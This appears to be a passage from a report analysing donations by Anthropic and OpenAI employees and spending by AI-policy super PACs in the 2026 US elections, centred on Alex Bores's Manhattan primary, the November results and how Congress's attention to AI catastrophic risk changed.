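Anthropic employees had made 302 reported gifts worth more than $880,000 by 31 March 2026, and OpenAI employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer. Anthropic donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, which implies about 70 donors, and the median donor gave $6,500. Three people gave a combined $285,000, nearly a third of the Anthropic total. Bores received $186,000. Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for the House in San Francisco, received more than $110,000. He had led the effort to pass SB 53, a state transparency law for AI developers.

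Staff at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which study AI safety, also gave to these two candidates, as did staff at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main donor.

The next table shows where Anthropic employees had sent money by mid-October, from Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page of its campaign finance tracker.

| Recipient | Total from Anthropic employees |
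|---|---|
| Public First and its two affiliated super PACs | $3,355,000 |
| DREAM NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores | $790,000 |
| AnthroPAC, the employees' own PAC | $360,000 |
| Alex Bores | $263,000 |
| Scott Wiener | $202,000 |
| Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado | $192,000 |
| Four other Democratic candidates | $123,000 |

Candidates received about 15% of this money. The table's figures can't be compared directly with the earlier $880,000, because the tracker covers a selected list of recipients. Bores couldn't spend his full total, because he lost the June primary and had to return the gifts meant for the general election.

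The individual entries show a donor bloc. At least 25 Anthropic employees gave to all three of Bores in New York, Wiener in California and Rutinel in Colorado, and many gave each candidate the maximum. Three employees also gave $7,000 each to Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, rivals in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. The tracker doesn't date these gifts, so the donors may have supported one candidate first and the other later. All seven candidates in the table are Democrats, so the bloc is easy to mistake for ordinary liberal tech donors.

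Some OpenAI employees gave to the opposite side from the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife gave a combined $50 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump, and to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI and spent heavily against Bores. By the end of June, 16 OpenAI employees had given Bores a total of $86,000 and 17 had given Wiener a total of $93,000, Mission Local found. One Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000 to Public First. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher, said he gave to Wiener partly because no law made AI companies tell the government when their systems broke into other computers.

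Direct gifts appeal to such donors for reasons besides the control they give a campaign. An engineer and a billionaire face the same $7,000 limit per candidate, so a rich funder can't simply replace the engineer's money. Most charitable money can't legally go to candidates, including what many Anthropic employees have already put into donor-advised funds, accounts from which they can only recommend grants to charities. Broadcasters must also sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rates shortly before an election, but super PACs don't get this discount.

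These totals still include people with other motives. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker sorts gifts by the employer named in the filing, so it would count a conservative co-founder and a safety researcher at Anthropic alike. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*). Nothing about those gifts suggests that AI risk was the motive.

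Federal data also omit donations to state campaigns. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reported that Anthropic employees gave to Massachusetts candidates and committees while legislators there were considering AI safety rules.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is the largest organisation on the safety side. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. It works through three super PACs. Public First is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans.

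| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September 2026 | From Public First Action | Other main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million), five other Anthropic employees ($2.2 million) |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | Public First ($4.1 million) |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | Public First ($0.3 million) |

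The figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. Public First buys no advertising itself and passes nearly all its money to the other two groups. Not counting those transfers, the three had raised about $29.7 million, of which $24.3 million came from Public First Action. The post-election filings due on 3 December cover money that arrived in the last weeks of the campaign.

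Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. If the group kept to this condition, the $24.3 million that reached the super PACs came from other donors. Public First Action has many other donors. It said it had raised more than $80 million when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. At that time, the group had publicly disclosed only Anthropic's gift.

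The condition on Anthropic's money limits Public First Action's election spending less than it seems to, because the group can use that money to pay for polling, staff and policy work and put more of its other money into elections. Tax law also bars a 501(c)(4) from making election work its main activity, so $40 million of non-election spending probably gives the group room for more campaigning. Amodei's personal gift came without Anthropic's condition.

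In public, the group asks for AI safeguards, with accountability and transparency as its top issue. Stewart has described its purpose as protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China. In July it began a $15 million project to support Republicans. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the first advertisements praised Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, among others, and the group planned more for members who had supported controls on chip exports or opposed preempting state AI laws. An office that receives such support learns that Public First Action cares about chips and state laws, but may not learn that many of the donors are worried about a catastrophe.

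Anthropic's stated aims are closer to that worry. It wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic is Public First Action's largest known donor, but the group doesn't have to follow it on these points.

### AnthroPAC, DREAM NYC and Guardrails Alliance

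AnthroPAC, the employee-funded PAC that Anthropic announced in April 2026, had raised $403,937 by 14 October and had given $198,250 to candidates by the start of December, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC*. Dozens of employees had paid five instalments of $416, probably through payroll deductions, since a year of these payments would total $4,992, just under the $5,000 limit. Its donors include salespeople, recruiters and lobbyists as well as researchers. A bipartisan board oversees it, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that it would support candidates in line with the company's interest in shaping federal AI policy. AnthroPAC looks more like an ordinary business PAC than a safety group, though some of its donors also give to safety groups.

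DREAM NYC existed to elect Bores. Its first donor was Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher, who started with $50,000 and gave $790,000 in all. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer, gave $200,000, and an employee of the trading firm Jane Street gave $100,000. The group spent about $2.48 million on Bores's campaign, according to an Inc. magazine article republished by the Center for Political Accountability (2026). Voters could see from the group's filings how much of its early money came from Ziegler.

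Guardrails Alliance is also a super PAC that discloses its donors, but it has a broader programme, campaigning for AI safety rules, workers' rights and limits on billionaires' influence over elections. Democratic organisers founded it with money from technology workers. Two OpenAI employees gave it $205,000, and it spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores.

### Safety donors and populist critics

Guardrails Alliance combines AI safety donors and populist critics of AI companies, who often want different things. Many safety donors work in the industry and want it to continue under strict rules. The populist critics object to AI companies because of lost jobs, data centres, harm to children or the power of billionaires, and they tend to see Anthropic as another company to oppose. Both groups supported Bores, which can make them look like one movement.

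Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders and head of the progressive media organisation More Perfect Union, has criticised safety groups for their "coziness around AI development" and accused them of spending money against people who want to pause it. A reader quoted this criticism under Eric Neyman's April 2026 post *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* and noted that Shakir liked Bores. The reader had wanted Coefficient Giving to support Bores to show populists whose side it was on, but on reflection worried that its support might turn populists against Bores.

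The two groups can disagree about the same bill. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that it would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government centre that tests AI models. In return, it would have preempted many state laws. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might accept that trade, but a child safety group or a union would probably refuse it because the state laws that protect its members might disappear.

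Leading safety organisations also opposed the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on murders and school shootings and left out the draft's safety provisions. Safety groups had allied with populists to defeat the earlier attempts at preemption, and Leicht argues that this alliance now limits what the safety groups can accept. A legislator who saw only the advertisements would have had little idea that the donors behind such groups were worried about advanced AI escaping human control.

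### What Neyman thought a donation could achieve

Neyman's argument for supporting Bores is the most explicit public account of why a safety donor should choose political giving. In the first half, he estimated that each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning would cost about $85,000, and he thought there was an even chance that the true figure was between $40,000 and $170,000. The table shows the basis for each input.

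| Input | Figure in October 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one extra vote | $300 | A guess that he said could be wrong by a factor of two |
| Chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | His forecast of how close the race would be |
| Bonus for giving on the first day | 2.5 times | His judgment of how much early money attracts endorsements |
| Allowance for hostile spending it might provoke | 10% | A guess |

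To value the seat, Neyman multiplied four more numbers. He guessed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Congress accounts for perhaps 10% of what the government decides on AI, and Bores might make Congress 2% better at it. He then doubled the result, because Bores might later do as much good in another post, such as a cabinet job:

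0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

On these figures, $85,000 lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 500,000, and a $7,000 gift lowers it by about one in six million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that gift would save about 1,300 lives on average, at roughly $5 each, while the best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life. Even if Neyman is too optimistic by a factor of several hundred, the gift would still look more cost-effective than giving to those charities. Someone who thinks government policy hardly affects the risk will reject this comparison, even if the estimate of how donations affect elections is accurate.

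The 5% and the 10% apply equally to any two candidates, so a donor's choice between them depends on the price of a percentage point and on the 2%. Congress has 535 members, so the average share is under 0.2%, and Neyman was assuming that Bores would matter about ten times as much as a typical member on AI. He reasoned that Bores might be the only member who both put AI safety first and understood it. That is possible, since few members had claimed the subject, but no data support the number. There is at least published research on the cost of a vote, and forecasters can check their guesses about close races against past results.

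Neyman also compared the seat with other uses of $8.5 million, which is what raising Bores's chance of winning by a hundred percentage points would cost at his estimated price per point. He thought that sum could create about ten careers in AI policy through training programmes, and he judged these substantially less valuable than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. The comparison is rough because later points would cost more than the first.

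By April 2026 he put Bores's chance of winning at 30%, up from 20%, but the cost of adding a percentage point had risen to more than $300,000. A gift of $3,500 would bring about five votes, down from twelve. Each dollar achieved less because the early bonus had expired and outside groups had spent so much on the race. The closeness of the contest only partly made up for this.

His 10% allowance had also covered only a little of what followed. Leading the Future made Bores its main target and spent about $6 million against him. Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him national press coverage. But his contacts in Washington told him that advisers were warning members of Congress not to support AI safety, for fear of the same treatment. He argued that a Bores victory would make the threat look empty. By the same reasoning, a defeat would make it look real, so donors who had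 raised Bores's profile had also made a loss more damaging.

### Undisclosed donors

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic that Public First Action campaigned for transparent AI companies while keeping its own donors secret. By the spring of 2026, the group had sent at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to its super PACs, and that figure has since more than quadrupled. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, disclosed all its donors but funds a 501(c)(4) that doesn't disclose its own.

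Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to Public First, told Transformer that using a non-profit in this way seemed "pretty standard". The practice is standard, and Transformer acknowledged that secret campaign money and secret AI development threaten the public in different ways. Some donors may also want to protect a future career in government.

These replies explain the secrecy, but voters still can't tell whether the $24.3 million came from twenty engineers worried about AI risk or one investor with shares in Anthropic. The group could ask donors to make larger gifts directly to its super PACs, as Amodei and Cohen did, and would lose only those who insist on secrecy.

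Transformer also reported that a government accountability group thought DREAM NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination. The public knew who the committee's donors were, but its independence from the campaign was in question.

### A company paying for rules on its own industry

Bores's opponents called him a pawn in a corporate fight. Jack Schlossberg, one of his rivals, told him at a debate that he was in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two companies and their leading executives and investors as one small group. It estimates that they have given more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits to shape the rules for their businesses. Citation Needed, a publication by Molly White, reports that critics have suggested the policies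 Anthropic supports would help its business.

The suspicion is reasonable, because strict rules cost less for a company that already tests its models carefully, and they may slow down its rivals. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it, covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training, so it would have spared small competitors and applied mainly to companies of Anthropic's size.

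The best evidence against a purely commercial motive is that OpenAI employees gave to Bores and Wiener even though their own president was funding the other side and stricter rules could reduce the value of their shares. Anthropic has also asked for a government power that could block its own products, but this is weaker evidence because a company can support a strict rule in public and bargain for a milder one in private. Anthropic employees have both beliefs and financial interests that favor giving, so their gifts can't show which matters more.

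### Pledges on a technical issue

Some AI safety donors think they can't judge candidates by asking how they will vote, as a gun group mostly can, because a candidate can promise to support AI safety without understanding it, and the bill that matters may not exist yet. One participant in their online discussions listed four conditions for support: the candidate should be good on AI safety and plainly qualified, the race should be winnable, and the office should be important or lead to an important one by about 2033. Few people meet all four, and first-time candidates rarely do.

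This caution protects donors from opportunists, but it also weakens the incentive for everyone else. The same writer acknowledged that most people outside the AI safety community don't know that candidates can expect this money, and thought that was fine. But legislators who have never heard of the money won't take up the issue to attract it. The writer put more hope in making powerful incumbents feel safe opposing the AI industry, which visible super PACs can do without asking for a pledge.

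Donors could also judge candidates by work that is harder to fake than a promise, such as drafting a bill or answering detailed questions about one. Neyman judged Bores, who had defended the RAISE Act against hostile questions in the Assembly, this way, but few candidates have a record like that.

### The money still to come

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns that current sums are small compared with what is coming. Employees of the leading AI companies will become rich when their employers sell shares to the public, and many want to spend the money on AI policy. Only a few organisations can receive it. Leicht expects donors either to give these organisations more than they can use or to hold back.

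Leicht thinks concentrated money is easy to attack. If a handful of similar groups represent AI safety, opponents can raise funds against them and spend in the same races. The safety side spent about $19 million on Bores's primary, but he lost to Micah Lasher, the early favourite. Leicht says that such fights drive candidates away from AI altogether and that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position. Safety donors also disagree with one another. Some want the strongest models kept inside the companies, some want gradual public release, and others want the government to take over. Leicht would like separate organisations for these views, with staff who can talk to nationalists, technology enthusiasts and the populist left in their own terms.

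The opposing argument is that one large group with a single strategy can use its money better. On this view, Democrats will probably write most technology regulation and can't win without unions and child safety groups, so donors should accept that alliance. Leicht answers that extra money achieves little once a group has persuaded a few politicians and given them a message that works with voters. This fits the small effects researchers have found for contributions, but the evidence about AI comes mostly from one primary.

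More variety would also make the donors harder to recognise as a bloc, a drawback Leicht doesn't discuss. If ten safety groups ask for ten different laws, a legislator may conclude that AI safety donors don't know what they want, and wait until they agree.

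## What AI money did in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections, and most of the results look like what party and district would have produced anyway. The money drew national attention to one race, a Democratic primary in Manhattan that the safety donors' candidate narrowly lost. In other races there is little sign that the spending moved votes. There is better evidence that candidates in both parties came to see ties to AI companies as something to attack.

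### Leading the Future

Opponents of strict AI rules organised on a large scale before safety donors did. In August 2025 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others launched Leading the Future with a promise of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). The group wants one national set of AI rules to override state laws, and it says it opposes policies that stifle innovation or help China take the lead. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's founders, have given $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

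In April 2026, the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That July, Citation Needed found $75.8 million in the federal filings of the group's three super PACs. Legislators deciding whether to fear the group would have heard the larger figure. It covers affiliated groups, including a non-profit that doesn't publish its donors, and may also include money that donors had only promised.

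Leading the Future's first target was Bores. In November 2025 the group pledged to keep him out of the House because of his work on the RAISE Act, and promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates" in other states who played politics with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Bores and his supporters described this as making an example of him. The group didn't use that phrase, but publicly promising to go after others amounts to much the same thing. By July it had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats, essentially all of it against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans.

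### The primary in New York's 12th district

The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who gets the seat. Representative Jerry Nadler's retirement had left it open. Bores's strongest rival was Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had been an aide to former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so he and Bores both supported AI rules.

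AI groups spent $27.41 million on the race, $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him, according to the news site AInauten, which summarised The Verge's reporting on federal filings. The table shows roughly where the money came from.

| Group | Position | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First's super PACs | For Bores | $13.1 million | Mostly Public First Action |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire |
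| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Jane Street |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $0.3 million | Technology workers and unions |
| Leading the Future's Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and others |

Press accounts put Public First's share at $12 million to $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two big networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores. The table subtracts the other network's spending from that total, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) gives a higher total of $29 million, which includes other technology groups.

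Transformer had counted only $9.7 million of this money by early June, so nearly two-thirds of the total arrived in the last three weeks. More than three-quarters of that late money supported Bores. Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher. If that is added to what Leading the Future spent on attacks, spending on the two sides was almost equal.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%. The Information put the gap at 5,000 votes, which implies that Bores received about 43,000. At the $300 per extra vote that Neyman first estimated to donors, the $19.26 million would have brought Bores about 64,000 votes, more than he got in all. At the $700 implied by Neyman's April estimate, it would have brought about 27,500, nearly two-thirds of Bores's total. Neyman was estimating the effect of small gifts to the campaign itself, so this rough comparison doesn't by itself show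 that he was wrong. But super PAC advertising on this scale must have been far less efficient than those gifts.

### Three ways to read the result

The simplest reading is that the deterrent worked, since Leading the Future targeted Bores and he lost. Bores's side had accepted that test beforehand. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote, as Neyman had, that a victory would make the threat look empty. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the group wanted to destroy one safety-minded politician as a warning to all the others. After the loss, Brad Carson of Public First told Politico that it was "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money the safety side could raise. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress dismissed this as spin to cover a failure.

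Others think the attacks made Bores famous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved. By March, after nearly $2 million of attack advertising, he was at 20% in a poll for Public First Action, one point ahead of Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought one could reasonably argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, because Lasher wants a moratorium on new data centres and Bores does not.

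These polling figures come from Bores's allies. Little-known candidates tend to gain support as a campaign goes on, and Bores was gaining while other groups spent millions promoting him. Nobody can say how much of his rise came from the attacks, the $19 million or Bores himself. But the attacks seem to have caused some of the supportive spending, because Public First had set itself up to counter Leading the Future.

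The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the result a draw. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company, and he promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If AI bills reach the House floor, Lasher will probably vote as Bores would have.

"Draw" fairly describes the effect on votes, but less so the effect on legislators' effort. Bores led the work on the RAISE Act and Lasher co-sponsored it, but only Bores became a target. A legislator who noticed this could conclude that co-sponsoring an AI bill is safe but writing one is dangerous. That would hurt AI safety more than losing a few votes, because AI safety legislation depends on the few members willing to draft it.

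Safety groups couldn't have kept answering every $8 million attack with $19 million in defence, so other legislators couldn't count on the protection Bores received. The three Public First super PACs had raised about $30 million by the end of September, enough to defend two candidates as heavily as they defended Bores. Leading the Future's network had $51.2 million left in July, enough for six more $8 million attacks.

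Leading the Future had promised to punish politicians across the country but did it only once, which gives other legislators less reason to believe the promise. Someone familiar with its strategy told Politico that another negative campaign on that scale was unlikely, and the group turned to supporting friendly candidates, starting with $600,000 for Jay Feely in an Arizona Republican primary. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

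### November results by network

Democrats won a landslide in November. They gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorted the results by who paid for the advertising. Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races on her list. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. The other two losing candidates were Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Buckhout's inclusion is doubtful because Leading the Future spent its $509,000 on her primary, which she won, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.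 Leading the Future's other candidates mostly won safe seats. The exception was Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who won a harder race.

Public First had tried to build support in both parties, and its results split between them. The next table covers only the candidates Gage names, so it omits Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
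|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, although the two networks want opposite things. The only Republican winner was Pete Ricketts, who kept his Senate seat in Nebraska. Overall, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. Public First had hoped for allies in both parties, but after its Republican losses, most of its allies in the new Congress will be Democrats.

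A third set of groups, including Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they thought too close to AI companies. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together. All six of Tomorrow Together's general-election targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Both groups attacked Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost in total. Nine were Republicans running in a Democratic landslide. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and the landslide can't easily explain his defeat. But one race is too few to show that the groups' money made the difference.

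Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours AI development, supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost.

### How much Public First spent

Public First says it spent $63 million, but at least $25 million of that does not appear in federal filings. According to Gage, all the super PACs on the safety and populist side had together reported $44.4 million by 6 November. You Can Push Back and DREAM NYC account for nearly $7 million of that, so Public First's share can't be more than about $38 million.

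Much of the gap probably comes from Public First Action's $15 million project to support Republican members of Congress. An advertisement that praises a member's record without asking for votes often doesn't count as election spending, so it may not appear in the data. The data also exclude state races. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Public First advertised for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, because he seemed to oppose overriding state AI laws. Leading the Future, which wants to override those laws, funded a PAC that also supported Donalds.

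Public First's own figure is probably the better measure of what it spent trying to influence politicians, while the filings better measure what it spent trying to elect them. Dividing the $63 million by its ten winners would be misleading because some of the money supported members it only wanted to thank.

### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future supported 28 candidates in the primaries, and 25 of them won, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. If each candidate already had a 90% chance of winning, about 25 would be expected to win even if the group's money had no effect. This record could mean that the group is good at guessing who will win, or that it prefers candidates with easy races.

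Fairshake's high win rate had the same explanation. Public First won ten of 17 races, a lower rate than Leading the Future's in the primaries. It had taken on harder races, several of them in support of Republicans, so the lower rate doesn't show that its advertising was worse.

A group's record of wins also depends on whether primaries or final results are counted. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary in Alabama's second district. He won the primary but lost in November, even though new boundaries had tilted the district towards his party.

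Losses also don't show that the money failed. A candidate who expected to lose by eight points and lost by three may have gained a lot from it. A fairer test would compare each candidate's vote with what forecasters expected before the AI groups started spending, or with how other candidates of the same party did in similar districts. Even then, if forecasts for single races are typically off by about five points, a comparison across all 68 House and Senate seats where AI super PACs spent money would detect an average effect only if it were at least 1.7 points.

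### Colorado and Florida

Colorado's eighth district shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the money from that of the landslide. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had written a state AI bill, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and You Can Push Back had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. Rutinel was also one of the three candidates Anthropic employees supported most heavily. A safety donor could reasonably count the seat as a success.

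But Evans held one of the most evenly divided districts in the country, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in the same election. A Democrat with no AI money might well have beaten him too. The safety money may have mattered more in the primary, where the national swing toward Democrats could not help one Democrat against another, but we can't know how the primary would have gone without it.

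In Florida's 25th district, the safety groups spent $765,000 supporting the Republican, Scott Singer, and $716,000 opposing another candidate, Daniel Franzese, according to Transformer. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November. Party explains the results in both Florida and Colorado, because the Democrat won each time. AI money would explain them only if the safety side was stronger in Colorado and weaker in Florida.

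Graham's loss in South Carolina, which became the standard example of AI money failing, may have had the same causes as two other Republican losses that night. Democrats also took Senate seats in Texas, where White lists only crypto money, and in Kansas, where an AI group had spent just $81,000.

### When the money becomes the attack

Candidates noticed early that voters might dislike AI money from either side. At a debate in June, Lasher said that Bores was telling only half the story when he complained about the company spending millions to defeat him, because Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were spending millions to elect him (Fortune (2026)). Bores made the same kind of attack on Leading the Future's donors, whom he called oligarchs. Lasher's one-sentence charge was quicker to make than Bores's explanation of how a company that wants strict rules differs from one that wants light ones.

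Other groups tried to make ties to AI money politically damaging for candidates. Advocacy organisations urged Democrats to turn down Leading the Future's support. Demand Progress, a progressive group, built a website called AI Money Watch that lists the candidates the network helps and how much it spends on them, according to Common Dreams. Guardrails Alliance said after the election that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic".

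By autumn, candidates in both parties were running against the industry. In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of Ohio's data centres" and blamed them for high electricity prices. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, stood beside a cow in an advertisement and promised to protect farms from "the bulldozers of big data" (Il Foglio, *Hated big tech*, 2026). Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026).

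The ballot measures are strong evidence that people don't want data centres nearby, but they don't show that voters punish candidates for taking AI money. Andrews's nickname for Graham was about data centres, which a voter could have disliked without knowing who had paid for Graham's advertising. A state Senate race in Utah is a slightly closer case. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, spoke out against AI super PAC money during his campaign and won, though he might have won anyway.

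Polls differ on how much voters cared. In the NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th, though it had risen more than any other issue. Opinion may have shifted by November, but the questions were also different. People who are asked directly about one subject often call it important, even if they would rank many others above it. The ranking is probably the better guide to what decides votes, but the exit poll is probably better for judging what voters are ready to hear in an advertisement.

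Neither poll measured how people react to learning who funds a candidate. An experiment could measure this by showing voters the same candidate funded by Anthropic employees, an OpenAI executive, a labour union or no named donor. Safety donors could then see whether voters distinguish them from the companies they want to regulate. Lasher's attack suggests that at least one successful politician expected that voters would not.

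Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has been steering small contributions from technology donors to other Democrats because he thinks voters will mind them less than billionaires' cheques, according to The Information. If he is right, safety donors have one more reason to prefer hard money. An engineer's $7,000 is on the public record, but an attack advertisement about it would be much weaker than one about a company's $20 million.

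## Whether donors have changed Congress's attention to AI safety

Members of Congress paid far more attention to severe harm from AI at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, but there is little public evidence that campaign donors caused the rise. Some members had taken up the subject before safety donors had much money in politics. The sharpest increase came in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Donors may have helped shape particular bills. Even a careful study would detect donors' influence only if it were large.

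### Members' public statements

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), by Zephaniah Roe, surveys what every member of Congress had said about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In January 2026, Roe used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the statements for how seriously the member took AGI, how much the member feared for humanity and how far competition with China drove the member's views.

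Only about 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. Roe names 21, including ten Republicans. Fourteen of the 21 showed at least some concern about safety, while the other seven, including Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, talked mainly about staying ahead of China. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

Roe acknowledged that the scores were noisy. GPT-4o might have given the same member different scores, so Roe averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probability. If 30 and 90 were equally likely, the member got 60, which looks like moderate concern but only reflects the model's uncertainty.

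The list also left out members who had spoken strongly about advanced AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* names seven who raised the subject at a House hearing in June 2025, and only three of them are on Roe's list. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican who is not on the list, told the hearing that anyone who felt no urgency "is not paying attention".

By November, 162 members of the next Congress (42 senators and 120 representatives) had made statements that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, according to *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), compared with the 14 members Roe found had shown some concern about safety.

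The two counts are not directly comparable. Amram used a different grading scheme, searched posts on X and included newly elected members. Claude did the first grading, and Amram then checked the grades for nearly every senator but a smaller share of House members. Still, Roe had found only five senators with any concern about safety, and new senators and looser grading are unlikely to account for the other 37 in Amram's count. The rise is probably real, but its size is unknown.

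Two surveys by journalists differ on whether party predicts a member's views on AI. In June, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted more than 250 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Newsweek later rated every sitting member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five subjects. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the party averages were close on four of them, including safety, but that on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

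Neither survey measures attention, because a member can have a firm opinion on AI and spend no time on it. Neither has an earlier edition for comparison. The NOTUS categories also depended partly on how members wanted to be seen. When the reporter asked members to check their classification, so many Democratic press officers objected to "critical" that about a dozen members moved out of that category.

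### Bills

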